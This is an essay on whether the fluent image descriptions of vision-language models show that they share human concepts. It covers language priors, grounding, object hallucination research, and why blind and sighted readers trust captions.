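# Inferring Shared Concepts from the Fluent Descriptions of Multimodal Models

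## What does a good image description seem to prove?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes in images and text and produces text. Describing photographs is one of its standard tasks, and current models do it in detailed, grammatical prose. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compares people's descriptions of pictures with those of nine systems from 2017 to 2025. One picture, a film still, shows a boy getting a vaccination. The 2017 system produced "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." A 2024 model from OpenAI described a medical professional giving an injection to a young patient who appeared to be "reacting energetically to the shot".

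Someone who reads the 2024 sentence beside the picture will probably conclude that the model recognised an injection, knows that injections hurt, and used that knowledge to make sense of the boy's behaviour. From this, they will probably infer that the model has roughly the same ideas of nurses, needles and pain as they do. That may be true, but the sentence supports some of these conclusions much better than others, and we need a few definitions to separate them.

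### Models, concepts and grounding

A typical vision-language model has three parts (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). The vision encoder turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In many models it cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and computes a vector for each square that also takes the other squares into account. A connector, often called the projector, converts these vectors into the format in which the language model represents words. The language model, a network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how passages continue, takes the converted vectors and the user's request and generates the description word by word.

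In the notation of *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder turns an image I into N vectors x₁, …, x_N, and the projector turns each xᵢ into a vector zᵢ of the length the language model works with. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), in Qwen 2.5 VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the converted vectors go into the language model's input beside the vectors for words.

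Vo sums up such a model as a machine that reasons over a "shared hidden representation of the world". This is fine as a picture to help students read architecture diagrams, but treating it as a finding would assume what needs to be shown. The design guarantees that image vectors and word vectors have the same format and can influence the same output, but not that they divide up a scene where people would.

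Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main options, which are that concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects such as the meanings of words. On the ability view, having the concept of a cat might amount to telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about them. For judging a machine's descriptions, it is enough to draw on the first two options and define a concept as an internal state that lets a system sort, recognise and reason about a kind of thing across new cases. A system that had only stored the right label for each of a thousand cat photographs would not qualify. This definition is less demanding than the one in Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, where a concept must also be an element that thinkers can recombine in deliberate conscious thought. It therefore leaves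 open whether any model is conscious.

A shared concept picks out the same things as the human concept and extends to new and unusual cases in the same way. Shea points out that "picking out" can mean either what a concept refers to or how a thinker uses it to sort things, sometimes wrongly. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles still has a concept that refers to the joint disease, but sorts some cases incorrectly. The second sense matters for image descriptions because tests can observe only sorting. Sharing therefore comes in degrees. Two people never sort everything alike, so the fair standard for a model is how much people agree with each other.

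A model can use the same word as a person without sharing the person's concept. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its pictures. Its answers agreed with a person's as long as the wolves stood in snow. They connect such cases to a thought experiment by the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language call out "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a momentary stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the speaker does fits all of these. Quine's rival meanings need never lead to different sorting, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts. The wolf case is more worrying here because wolves also appear without snow, so the classifier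 can fail on a photograph of a wolf on grass.

Finally, grounding is the dependence of a statement about an image on what the image shows. The term is also used more broadly for the link between words and the things people perceive. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) studied this broader kind in *Grounded Concreteness* by giving the same written questions, without pictures, to two text-only Llama models from Meta and the vision-language models built on them. The vision-language versions answered more questions correctly (77.5% against 68.0% for the smaller pair, 85.5% against 78.8% for the larger), and their lead was greatest on the questions with the most concrete vocabulary. This is some evidence that training on images brings a model's handling of words like "apple" closer to that of humans, although the vision-language versions had also had more training. It does not show whether a model's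 statement about a particular photograph depends on that photograph, which is grounding in the narrower sense.

### Three claims in one impression

The impression that a model "saw what was going on" bundles together three claims:

- Accuracy: the description is true of the image.
- Grounding: the model used the image to produce it.
- Shared concepts: the model sorts the world as people do.

Accuracy is the easiest to check, but even that is harder than it looks. Another of Murlidaran and Eckstein's pictures shows a surfer. The OpenAI model describes him as "maneuvering his board on a breaking wave", while the human description says he has been thrown from the board and is falling backward. The model gets the surfer and the wave right but the event wrong. The researchers offer this picture as an example of a simple scene that models and people describe similarly, and the two descriptions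 are similar by the usual measures.

A description can be accurate without being grounded in the image. If a text-only system is told that a photograph comes from a surfing magazine, it could offer the caption "a man riding a wave", which would be true of many photographs in the issue. A false description can also be grounded. In one film still, Google's Gemini mistook a lamp on the wall for a second gun, an error evidently prompted by something in the image.

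A model can be accurate and grounded without sharing human concepts. The wolf classifier was both when the picture contained snow. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) reports a less extreme gap between 19 current models and people, using altered versions of scenes to work out which object matters most to a description. The models' choice of the most important object matched the human choice in 57% to 65% of scenes, depending on the model, while two groups of people matched each other in 73%. How much this reveals about concepts is debatable, since a model could have an ordinary concept of a guitar and merely give the guitar less weight in its sentence. Murlidaran and Eckstein covered one third of each picture at a time and similarly found that recent models sometimes depend on different parts of a scene than people do, even when their descriptions are about as good.

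### The inference, step by step

Written out, the reader's reasoning about the vaccination picture goes like this:

1. The model produced a description that a person might well have written.
2. People produce such descriptions by looking at the scene and sorting what they see under human concepts.
3. Whatever produces humanlike descriptions does so in the human way. *(This is the weak premise.)*
4. Therefore the model sorted what was in the image under human concepts.

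The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first two are reasonable, but hardly anyone would defend premise 3 if asked directly. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found it in neuroscience research that compares artificial networks with brains, where the implicit rule was "if the model correlates with human data, then the model does what humans do". They argue that only the reverse rule has support: if a model does what humans do, then its output will correlate with human data. Inferring the mechanism from the correlation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

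Guest and Martin illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Both clocks tell the time well, but knowing how one works doesn't tell you how the other does. Guest and Martin also noticed that researchers apply the rule only to successes. When a network makes a bizarre mistake that no person would make, such as classifying a panda as a gibbon after an imperceptible change to the pixels, researchers usually say that the network needs some adjustment. But by their own rule, a network that does what humans do should not make that mistake.

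Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the same step the "ascription fallacy" and offer Centaur as a test case. Centaur is a language model further trained on more than ten million choices by participants in psychological experiments. It predicts such choices well, and its makers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models, which lacked that training, retrieved information about one of the experiments, and these models fit human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. So a close match to people does not require training on their choices. The result is weaker evidence that very different mechanisms can produce the match, because all the systems compared were large language models.

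Premise 3 probably seems natural because it works for other people. When a friend describes a photograph, we can safely assume that the friend saw it in much the usual way, mainly because the friend has human eyes, a human brain and a childhood among the same sorts of objects. The description itself is only a small part of the reason. Rane and colleagues make this point about words in general. They say that people can assume a great deal about what another person means, but lack the same grounds for assuming it about a machine.

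### How far a description should move belief

An argument can fail as a proof and still carry some weight. *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of a Socrates who is always in a foul mood after rising early. His foul mood does not prove that he rose early, since other things may have annoyed him. Most reasoning in real life is inductive, however, and for inductive purposes the mood is a clue. The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Let S be the hypothesis that a model shares the relevant human concepts and D the observation of a good description. Bayes' rule then gives

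P(S | D) / P(not S | D) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(D | S) / P(D | not S)].

On the left are the odds on S after the observation. On the right are the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with even odds that a model has shared concepts. A model with shared concepts would describe an ordinary photograph well with probability 0.95. A model without them might still do so with probability 0.80, because its developers trained it for this job on enormous numbers of human captions. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so a good description raises belief in shared concepts from 50% to about 54%. A harder test would use pictures where the usual cues mislead, such as the wolf on grass. Suppose a model with shared concepts passes this test with probability 0.9 and a model without them passes with probability 0.2. The ratio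 is then 4.5, and passing raises belief from 50% to about 82%.

| Observation (invented numbers) | Probability with shared concepts | Probability without them | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good description of an ordinary photograph | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Bad description of an ordinary photograph | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Pass on the harder test | 0.90 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Failure on the harder test | 0.10 | 0.80 | 11% |

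Models describe thousands of photographs well, but these descriptions provide less evidence than their number suggests because they aren't independent. If they were, ten good descriptions would multiply the odds by about 5.6 and bring belief to 85%. The rival hypothesis is that the system has learned cues that work reliably on ordinary photographs. Once such a system has described nine beach scenes well, it is close to certain to describe the tenth well. Later descriptions of the same kind therefore have a likelihood ratio near 1, and a description of an unusual picture provides more evidence than another hundred descriptions of usual ones.

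The table also makes a bad description look more informative than a good one, but a model with shared concepts might describe an image badly for an incidental reason. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which defends the possibility of minds in language models against quick dismissals, argues that a failure shows a missing capacity only if no equally good explanation leaves the capacity in place. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give an example from animal research. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects, because they did badly when an experimenter hid a reward in a container and moved it. Later work showed that the container itself distracted the dogs. In the invented example, if incidental problems like this made a model with shared concepts give bad descriptions 15% of the time rather than 5%, a bad description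 would lower belief in shared concepts only to about 43%.

### What depends on it for AI risk

The inference matters for AI risk because an AI system needs some grasp of the things human values are about in order to respect those values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a machine infers what people want from what they do, ignoring differences in concepts can lead it to systematically wrong conclusions about their values. Some researchers expect this problem to largely disappear as models acquire human concepts by learning from human data or from the same world humans live in. That would make alignment easier, and fluent descriptions of photographs (or fluent talk about human values) look like early confirmation. But if these researchers are wrong, the same fluency would hide the problem. *My AI Model Delta Compared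 To Yudkowsky*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes the pessimistic case, in which full alignment with human values is out of reach because human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI system's internal terms.

Wentworth himself is more hopeful. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he argues that a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about trees without containing anything simple that stands for "tree". Yet neural networks trained only to predict often do contain something simple that responds to trees, such as a single neuron or a direction in the network's activity. He explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, which summarises the information about a clump of matter that is relevant far away and drops the details that noise wipes out. Such summaries are useful to any predictor with limited capacity, whether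 it is a brain or a network. Wentworth put the chance that predictive training produces a simple internal counterpart of human values at about 70%, and the chance that the whole route leads to an aligned system in the short term at only about 10%. He later narrowed the claim to the things that people value and said he was agnostic about whether the values themselves are natural abstractions. His evidence about trees came from looking inside networks rather than from their captions.

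A later paper, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), gives the idea a mathematical form. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different hidden variables. In each agent's model, the hidden variable accounts for everything that links X₁ and X₂. The paper proves that Alice can be sure Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, exactly when hers can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Temperature is the standard example. It can be worked out from either of two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no information about the other. If "tree" or "injection" is like temperature in this way, an agent that predicts the same observations and explains the link between them must have the information, though perhaps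 in a form that is hard to extract. Without that extra condition, even perfect agreement about the observations guarantees nothing about the concepts behind them, and a model that writes good captions for ordinary photographs has shown much less than perfect agreement.

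## Where do the words of an image description come from?

A vision-language model writes a description one word at a time, and each word depends on both the image and the words before it. So we can't tell from a good description alone how much of it came from the image. Researchers can partly measure this, but the measurements only make sense if we understand how the model writes.

### One photograph, step by step

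One example is PaliGemma, an open model from Google that *A Grounded Typology of Word Classes* (Haley, Goldwater and Ponti, 2024) used to study captions in 30 languages. The model receives a photograph as a square of 224 by 224 pixels. The vision encoder turns it into 256 vectors, one for each patch in a 16 by 16 grid, and the projector, which in PaliGemma is a single matrix multiplication, converts them for the language model. The user's request comes after these vectors in the sequence.

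*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) examined the image vectors inside such models and found that fewer than 7% carried recognisable information about an object in the picture, even at the layer where the share was highest. The 256 vectors therefore can't be read as a set of labels such as "sand" or "hand". The low share may explain why models can often answer simple questions about objects after researchers discard many of the image vectors at random.

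The language model passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions, with weights that add up to 1. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. These entries, called tokens, are words or pieces of words. The software then picks one, either by taking the most probable (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. It adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole description is the product of the probabilities at each step:

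p(w₁, …, wₙ | image, request) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | image, request, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

The image vectors stay available throughout, but so does everything the model has already written, including its mistakes, and in this basic procedure it can't change earlier words.

### The language prior and the image's contribution

For any single word, the following identity holds (the request is left out to keep it short):

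log p(word | image, text so far) = log p(word | text so far) + log [p(word | image, text so far) / p(word | text so far)].

The first term on the right is the language prior, which the model computes from the text alone. The second term, which Haley and colleagues call the word's groundedness, is the contribution of the image. It is positive if the image makes the word more probable, negative if less probable, and zero if the image makes no difference.

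Suppose a model has written "a man on a beach holding a", and the picture shows a man with a ladder. The numbers are invented.

| Next word | Probability from the text alone | Effect of the image | Probability with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| surfboard | 0.40 | × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| ladder | 0.002 | × 50 | 0.10 |

The image favours "ladder" over "surfboard" by 100 to 1, but the text favours "surfboard" by 200 to 1. Together they favour "surfboard" by 2 to 1, so greedy decoding will choose the wrong word every time, even though the model got a lot of evidence from the image.

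The split needs some care because the "text so far" already reflects the image. The model presumably wrote "beach" because the picture shows one. After "beach", the word "sand" is easy to predict, so its image term will be small even though the picture shows sand. The image terms for all the words add up to log [p(description | image) / p(description)], which is how much the image contributed to the description as a whole. How this total divides among the words depends on their order. Haley and colleagues found, for example, that "shore" tends to have low groundedness because it usually comes after words like "boat" or "lake".

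The prior is also hard to estimate in practice, because a model trained with images has no well-defined behaviour without them. It may write a confident description of a picture that nobody supplied (a "mirage"). PaliGemma's language part behaved so badly without an image that Haley and colleagues trained a separate copy on captions alone to estimate the prior. Other researchers blank out the image vectors, add heavy noise to the picture or average over other pictures. The choice of method somewhat affects the size of the image term.

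### Fluency takes little from the picture

Haley and colleagues found that the image contributes most to nouns, then to adjectives, then to verbs, and less to grammatical words such as articles and prepositions. This ranking was much the same across their 30 languages. They found little consistent evidence that the image contributes to conjunctions at all. Among nouns, the image contributes more to "zebra" than to "woman", because a zebra is harder to guess.

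Even when naming an object, a model may need the image only for the start of the name. In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) give the example of "peanut butter", which a model can complete from "peanut bu" without the image. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026) found a similar pattern in "Nintendo Wii console". When they replaced the image with a very noisy copy, the probabilities changed for the first token, "N", and for "console", but hardly at all for the tokens between.

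*Steer Where It Matters* (2026) compared token probabilities with and without the image across whole answers. The probabilities were nearly equal for most tokens, and a small share of tokens accounted for most of the image's effect. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) reports the same concentration in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model, on math problems that depend on a diagram.

Grammar requires almost no information from the image, and typical detail requires little. A model that has correctly identified a beach can add sand, waves and a sunny day, and will usually be right. Grammar and typical detail make a description read as though a person wrote it, but a system with a good prior and only a rough sense of the scene would produce them too. The informative words are the few that could not have been predicted from the text alone.

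A small image term doesn't mean that a word is probably false. In Shen and colleagues' analysis of 500 descriptions, the tokens that barely depended on the image included most of the real objects as well as most of the invented ones. They also report that about 95% of invented objects occur within three tokens of such a token, and take this as a sign that the language side causes the errors. But most tokens barely depend on the image, so I would expect a high figure for almost any kind of word.

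*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) removed the image vectors partway through the language model's layers. This did fairly little harm to one-word answers but made captions much worse, which suggests that a model uses the image repeatedly while it writes a longer text, not only at the start.

### Why later words are less reliable

*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) split 1,500 captions written by LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, into 4,989 claims and checked whether the objects mentioned in each were in the picture. In the first claim of a caption, 4.1% of the objects were not. The share rose to 6.8% in the second claim, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards.

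One reason may be that the image's influence fades. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the image term at each step by running the model with and without the image vectors. For LLaVA-1.5, it averaged 0.39 in the first half of a description and 0.07 in the second. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the image made a typical word about 1.5 times as probable early and 1.07 times as probable later. For Shikra, another 2023 model, the average fell from 1.13 to 0.41. Some of this decline is harmless, since a long text already contains much of the information the image could provide.

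One error can also lead to others, because the model uses its own mistakes as context just as it uses correct words. Once it has wrongly written "surfboard", the prior for "wetsuit" and "waiting for a wave" goes up, and the next sentence may be about surfing.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, offer a third explanation: the model runs out of things it can recognise but carries on writing. They tested this by cropping pictures to the central third of their area, or by putting two sentences of description into the request and asking for other details. In both cases the invented objects appeared earlier, which is hard to explain by length alone. They also described each picture using five different requests and found that about 70% of the invented objects appeared in at least two of the five descriptions. So the errors depend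 on something in the picture, though this could be a misleading shape or just the type of scene, as when a kitchen leads the model to mention a refrigerator that isn't there.

### How training can teach guessing

Developers typically train these models on detailed answers, adjusting them to give each next word of the answer a higher probability. Suppose a training picture shows a dining table, and the answer mentions a fork too small for the encoder to detect. The model can still reduce its error by making "fork" more probable whenever it describes a dining table. If this happens often enough, the model learns to supply the detail whether or not the encoder detects it. It will learn to express uncertainty, or to end the description, only if something in the training rewards that.

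Shen and colleagues' experiments with LLaVA-1.5 give some support to this account. They used the CHAIR score, which checks the objects in a description against a list of those in the picture. (Rohrbach and colleagues, who introduced it in 2018, had already linked invented objects to language priors.) After ordinary training on 150,000 examples, 57.0% of the model's descriptions contained at least one invented object. Another training method, which leaves the model freer to stop, reduced this to 24.4% and cut the length of the descriptions by almost half. But the model also named fewer of the objects that were there, 66.9% instead of 78.7%.

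Giving image-dependent words more weight in training may not fix the problem. Shen and colleagues conclude that it makes hallucination worse, but the share of descriptions with an invented object rose in two of their five comparisons and fell in the other three. If the encoder can't detect a detail, putting more weight on the word for it may just teach the model to guess more confidently.

### The Los Alamos score

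If guesses come from the text, checking where the model's attention goes might catch them. *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), a news release from Los Alamos National Laboratory, presents a tool for this called the Prelim Attention Score, which comes from the paper *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025). "Prelim" is the paper's term for the words the model has already written. When the model names an object, the score adds up the attention weights on those words, averaged over the parallel attention units in the first layer. A high score is a warning that the object may be invented.

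Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested the score on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, each with about seven billion parameters. The models described 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and 5,823 from a similar collection called Pascal VOC. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen invented object scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 50% is chance. The Prelim Attention Score averaged 85.0%. The next-best method, which uses attention to the image instead, averaged 80.3%, although it did better on COCO with MiniGPT-4 (88.0% against 85.6%).

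They also estimated the image's contribution more directly, by comparing the model's predictions for the real picture with its average predictions over a fixed set of other pictures. This gave figures between 74.5% and 82.2%, depending on how they measured the difference. Both results support the idea that invented objects depend less on the image than real ones do.

I am less convinced that the score isolates reliance on the model's own words. In the first layer, low attention to the user's request is almost as good a warning sign as a high score (84.7% against 84.8% on COCO). Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the weights having to add up to 1, but position could also contribute. The score sums over all earlier words, so it will tend to rise as the text grows. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) confirms that objects mentioned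 later are more likely to be invented, so a detector that only counted words would get some of these cases right.

*AdaIAT* (2026) reports the opposite relation: models attend more to the earlier text when they name real objects than when they name invented ones. It attributes this to the earlier text containing a summary of what the model took from the picture, so attending to that text can be a way of using the image. The same point applies to "beach" and "sand". The direction of the effect may depend on how the attention is added up, and in any case the models in the Los Alamos tests date from 2023.

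### Blind or silenced?

The surfboard example suggests that a model can have useful visual evidence and still give the wrong answer. In *Not Blind but Silenced*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that hallucination generally occurs because the language prior overpowers visual information that survives inside the model. They propose a correction that needs no further training. For each picture, the method chooses an object that clashes with the scene, such as a fire truck for an underwater photograph, and pastes it into the background. It then compares the model's predictions with and without the object. If they barely change, the method infers that the prior dominates and applies a penalty. It also boosts visual features that stay stable when the background changes.

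The tests used the models Shikra, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT. One of the tests, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. In its hardest version, the absent objects it asks about are ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

| Model | POPE accuracy, hardest version: before → after | Descriptions with an invented object: before → after |
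|---|---|---|
| Shikra | 78.3% → 79.5% | 46.8% → 41.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 80.1% → 84.7% | 48.3% → 40.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 75.0% → 78.4% | 50.9% → 41.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 80.1% → 85.7% | 40.7% → 35.4% |

In one street scene, LLaVA-NeXT originally described a boat in the background. With the correction, it described an orange kayak on the roof of a car, which was what the picture showed.

Since the correction adds no information about the original scene, the gains suggest that the models had some evidence they weren't using. But the correction removed only about a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's errors on the hardest POPE questions, and only 6% of Shikra's. The models may lack the visual information needed to avoid the remaining errors. Part of the gain may also come from the models answering "no" more often. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose by 4.5 points, but its F1 score, which gives no credit for correct "no"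 answers, rose by only 1.6.

The penalty also has a weakness. If a sofa is in plain view, pasting a polar bear behind it shouldn't make "sofa" less probable, so a correct word can look just like a guess. This is presumably why the method needs the boost. With the penalty alone, LLaVA-1.5's F1 score fell slightly below its starting value. The more direct evidence that information is "silenced" is mainly a few worked examples, including one in which "yes" and "no" alternate as the more probable answer from layer to layer before the model gives the wrong one. A better test would measure what the encoder holds and compare it with the answers.

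### Why not remove the prior?

The identity above is Bayes' rule in logarithms, and the prior in it is not a defect. An observer with unclear evidence should take into account what is usually there. For example, a small grey blur beside a plate is probably a fork.

Favero and colleagues' method counteracts the prior by adding extra copies of the image term to each word's log probability, with more copies as the description gets longer. In the ladder example, one extra copy multiplies 0.20 by 0.5 and 0.10 by 50, so "ladder" scores far higher. But the same correction can introduce an error when the man really is holding a surfboard. Suppose the image raises "surfboard" from 0.40 to 0.90 and "fin" from 0.0001 to 0.004. That multiplies "surfboard" by 2.25 but "fin" by 40, because "fin" started so low, and with two extra copies "fin" overtakes "surfboard". Favero and colleagues therefore switch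 their method off when the model is already confident. With this safeguard, it reduced the share of invented objects in captions by 25% for a larger version of LLaVA. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that accuracy dropped sharply when they set their penalty too high.

People use expectations too. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) summarises eye-tracking experiments in which people listened to sentences about a scene in front of them. The listeners used the scene and the sentence so far to predict what was coming, and looked towards the likely object before it was mentioned. Since people and models both rely on priors, the important question is whether clear evidence can overrule them. Someone who saw the beach photograph for a fraction of a second might also report a surfboard, but after a proper look they would be nearly certain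 about the ladder, because a clear photograph provides much stronger evidence than 100 to 1.

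## Why do readers take fluent description for humanlike sight?

A fluent image description can lead readers to conclude that it is correct and safe to act on, and that whatever produced it saw the scene much as a person would. Readers can draw either conclusion without the other. A shopper trusts a barcode scanner without thinking that it sees the tin, and a parent can be sure that a three-year-old saw something in the garden while doubting that it was a tiger. Researchers have studied the first conclusion mostly with blind people who use image-description apps, and the second mostly with users of text chatbots.

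### A report implies a witness

When people describe a scene in detail, they have normally looked at it. In his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation", the British philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are cooperating, and that cooperative speakers follow certain rules, one of which is not to say things for which they lack adequate evidence. So if a friend mentions that the man in the photograph has a red scarf, a listener can infer that she has grounds for saying so, most obviously that she saw the scarf.

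Details strengthen this inference, which is reasonable when a person is speaking. Inventing details takes effort, and each one adds to the risk of getting caught, so people who haven't looked tend to stay vague. A vision-language model has no such reason to be vague, since its training can teach it to guess at details. A detail like the red scarf is therefore weaker evidence of looking when it comes from a model, but listeners are used to hearing such details from people.

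Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, asked 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. The answers came from human experts, OpenAI's GPT-4V (2023) and Google's Gemini. The blind and low-vision raters gave all three kinds high marks for plausibility, averaging 0.84 out of 1. In interviews, they said extensive detail made an answer seem more correct and expressions of uncertainty made it seem less correct. Sighted raters who could see the photographs judged correctness instead, and scored Gemini significantly lower than the other two.

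Some of the photographs were too blurry or badly framed to answer the question. Across the full set of 600 questions, GPT-4V flagged 82% of the unanswerable ones and Gemini only 14%. Gemini's answers were about 16 words long, against 73 for GPT-4V's, yet the blind raters trusted them because they rarely hedged. Under Grice's rule, a speaker with poor evidence ought to express doubt, so GPT-4V's hedges should often have counted in its favour, though it also declined some questions that it could have answered.

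### Easy text and long text

Text that is easy to process tends to seem truer. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency". In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy ones true somewhat more often. In a 2000 experiment, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh varied the wording. Readers rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks", which means the same but doesn't rhyme. The advantage shrank when the researchers told readers to separate a saying's content from its poetic qualities.

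A common explanation is that statements that are easy to read feel familiar, and familiar statements are true more often than unfamiliar ones, so readers treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. This rule of thumb doesn't help with image descriptions, because a sentence about a surfboard that isn't in the image reads as smoothly as a sentence about one that is.

Length has a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using text questions rather than images. Each of their 301 participants read a language model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants saw the model's ordinary explanations. For the others, the researchers prompted the model to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one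 or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored an AUROC of 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, where 50% is chance, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, at about 75% to 78%, but their ordinary explanations mostly failed to convey which answers were doubtful.

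Some of the extra confidence might be reasonable if readers could check the extra reasons, but few of these participants could. On the questions where they gave their own answer after reading GPT-3.5's, they got 51% right, and the model alone got 52%. When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases where the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, people were better at judging which answers to believe. Hedging is a good guide when it tracks the model's chance of error, which it did not do in Gemini's answers to blurry photographs.

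If the effect of length carries over to image descriptions, it will often mislead readers. The later claims in LLaVA-1.5's captions were the least reliable, so extra sentences would have raised readers' confidence while adding more errors. Part of the effect may come from detail, since raters prefer specific descriptions to merely long ones. Current apps write long descriptions. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind users of Be My AI, a popular description app, and found that its replies were typically more than ten times as long as what the users typed.

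### People also trusted short, clumsy captions

Fluency and length can't be the whole explanation, because people trusted captions that were neither fluent nor long. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, first interviewed six blind Twitter users as they went through 14 tweets with pictures. Microsoft software had written most of the captions. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important, and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that some captions would be wrong and explained how the wording indicated the software's confidence.

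In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people might say "our best days are behind us" and called on her readers to prove them wrong. The picture showed her walking onto a stage in front of a crowd. The caption gave a low-confidence warning, then read "it's a man is doing a trick on a skateboard at night". One participant made sense of this by supposing that the skateboarder was an older man, and said she would probably have retweeted the picture. In another tweet, the New York Times asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption described someone holding a tennis racquet, and a participant suggested that this might be a gay tennis player.

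The skateboard caption was short, tentative and ungrammatical, but its readers had no picture to compare it with. One participant said that she had to trust the captions for that reason. Readers also expected a tweet and its picture to belong together. Grice's account covers this expectation too, because another of his rules is to be relevant. When a remark seems irrelevant, a listener who assumes the speaker is cooperating looks for an interpretation that makes it relevant. Readers could connect the caption to Clinton's tweet by supposing that the picture showed an elderly skateboarder. This is usually a good way to understand people, but when a caption is wrong, it leads readers to explain away the mismatch that could have revealed the error.

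MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people. They kept the captions fixed and varied only how the software's confidence was worded. For example, some participants read that there was an 80% chance of a cat on the counter, and others that there was a 20% chance the caption was wrong. Stressing the possibility of error made no significant difference to trust in the captions overall, but it lowered trust in captions that fitted their tweets badly from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. The stated confidence was sometimes badly wrong, as when the software gave a 98% chance of a horse for a picture of an alligator.

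### Trust in today's apps

Captions have improved a great deal since then, and much of people's trust in them is now justified. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind or low-vision people an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The participants made 551 diary entries and rated their trust in the information at 3.76 out of 5 on average. (The preliminary report, Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, gives 3.75, from 48 rated entries by six of these people.)

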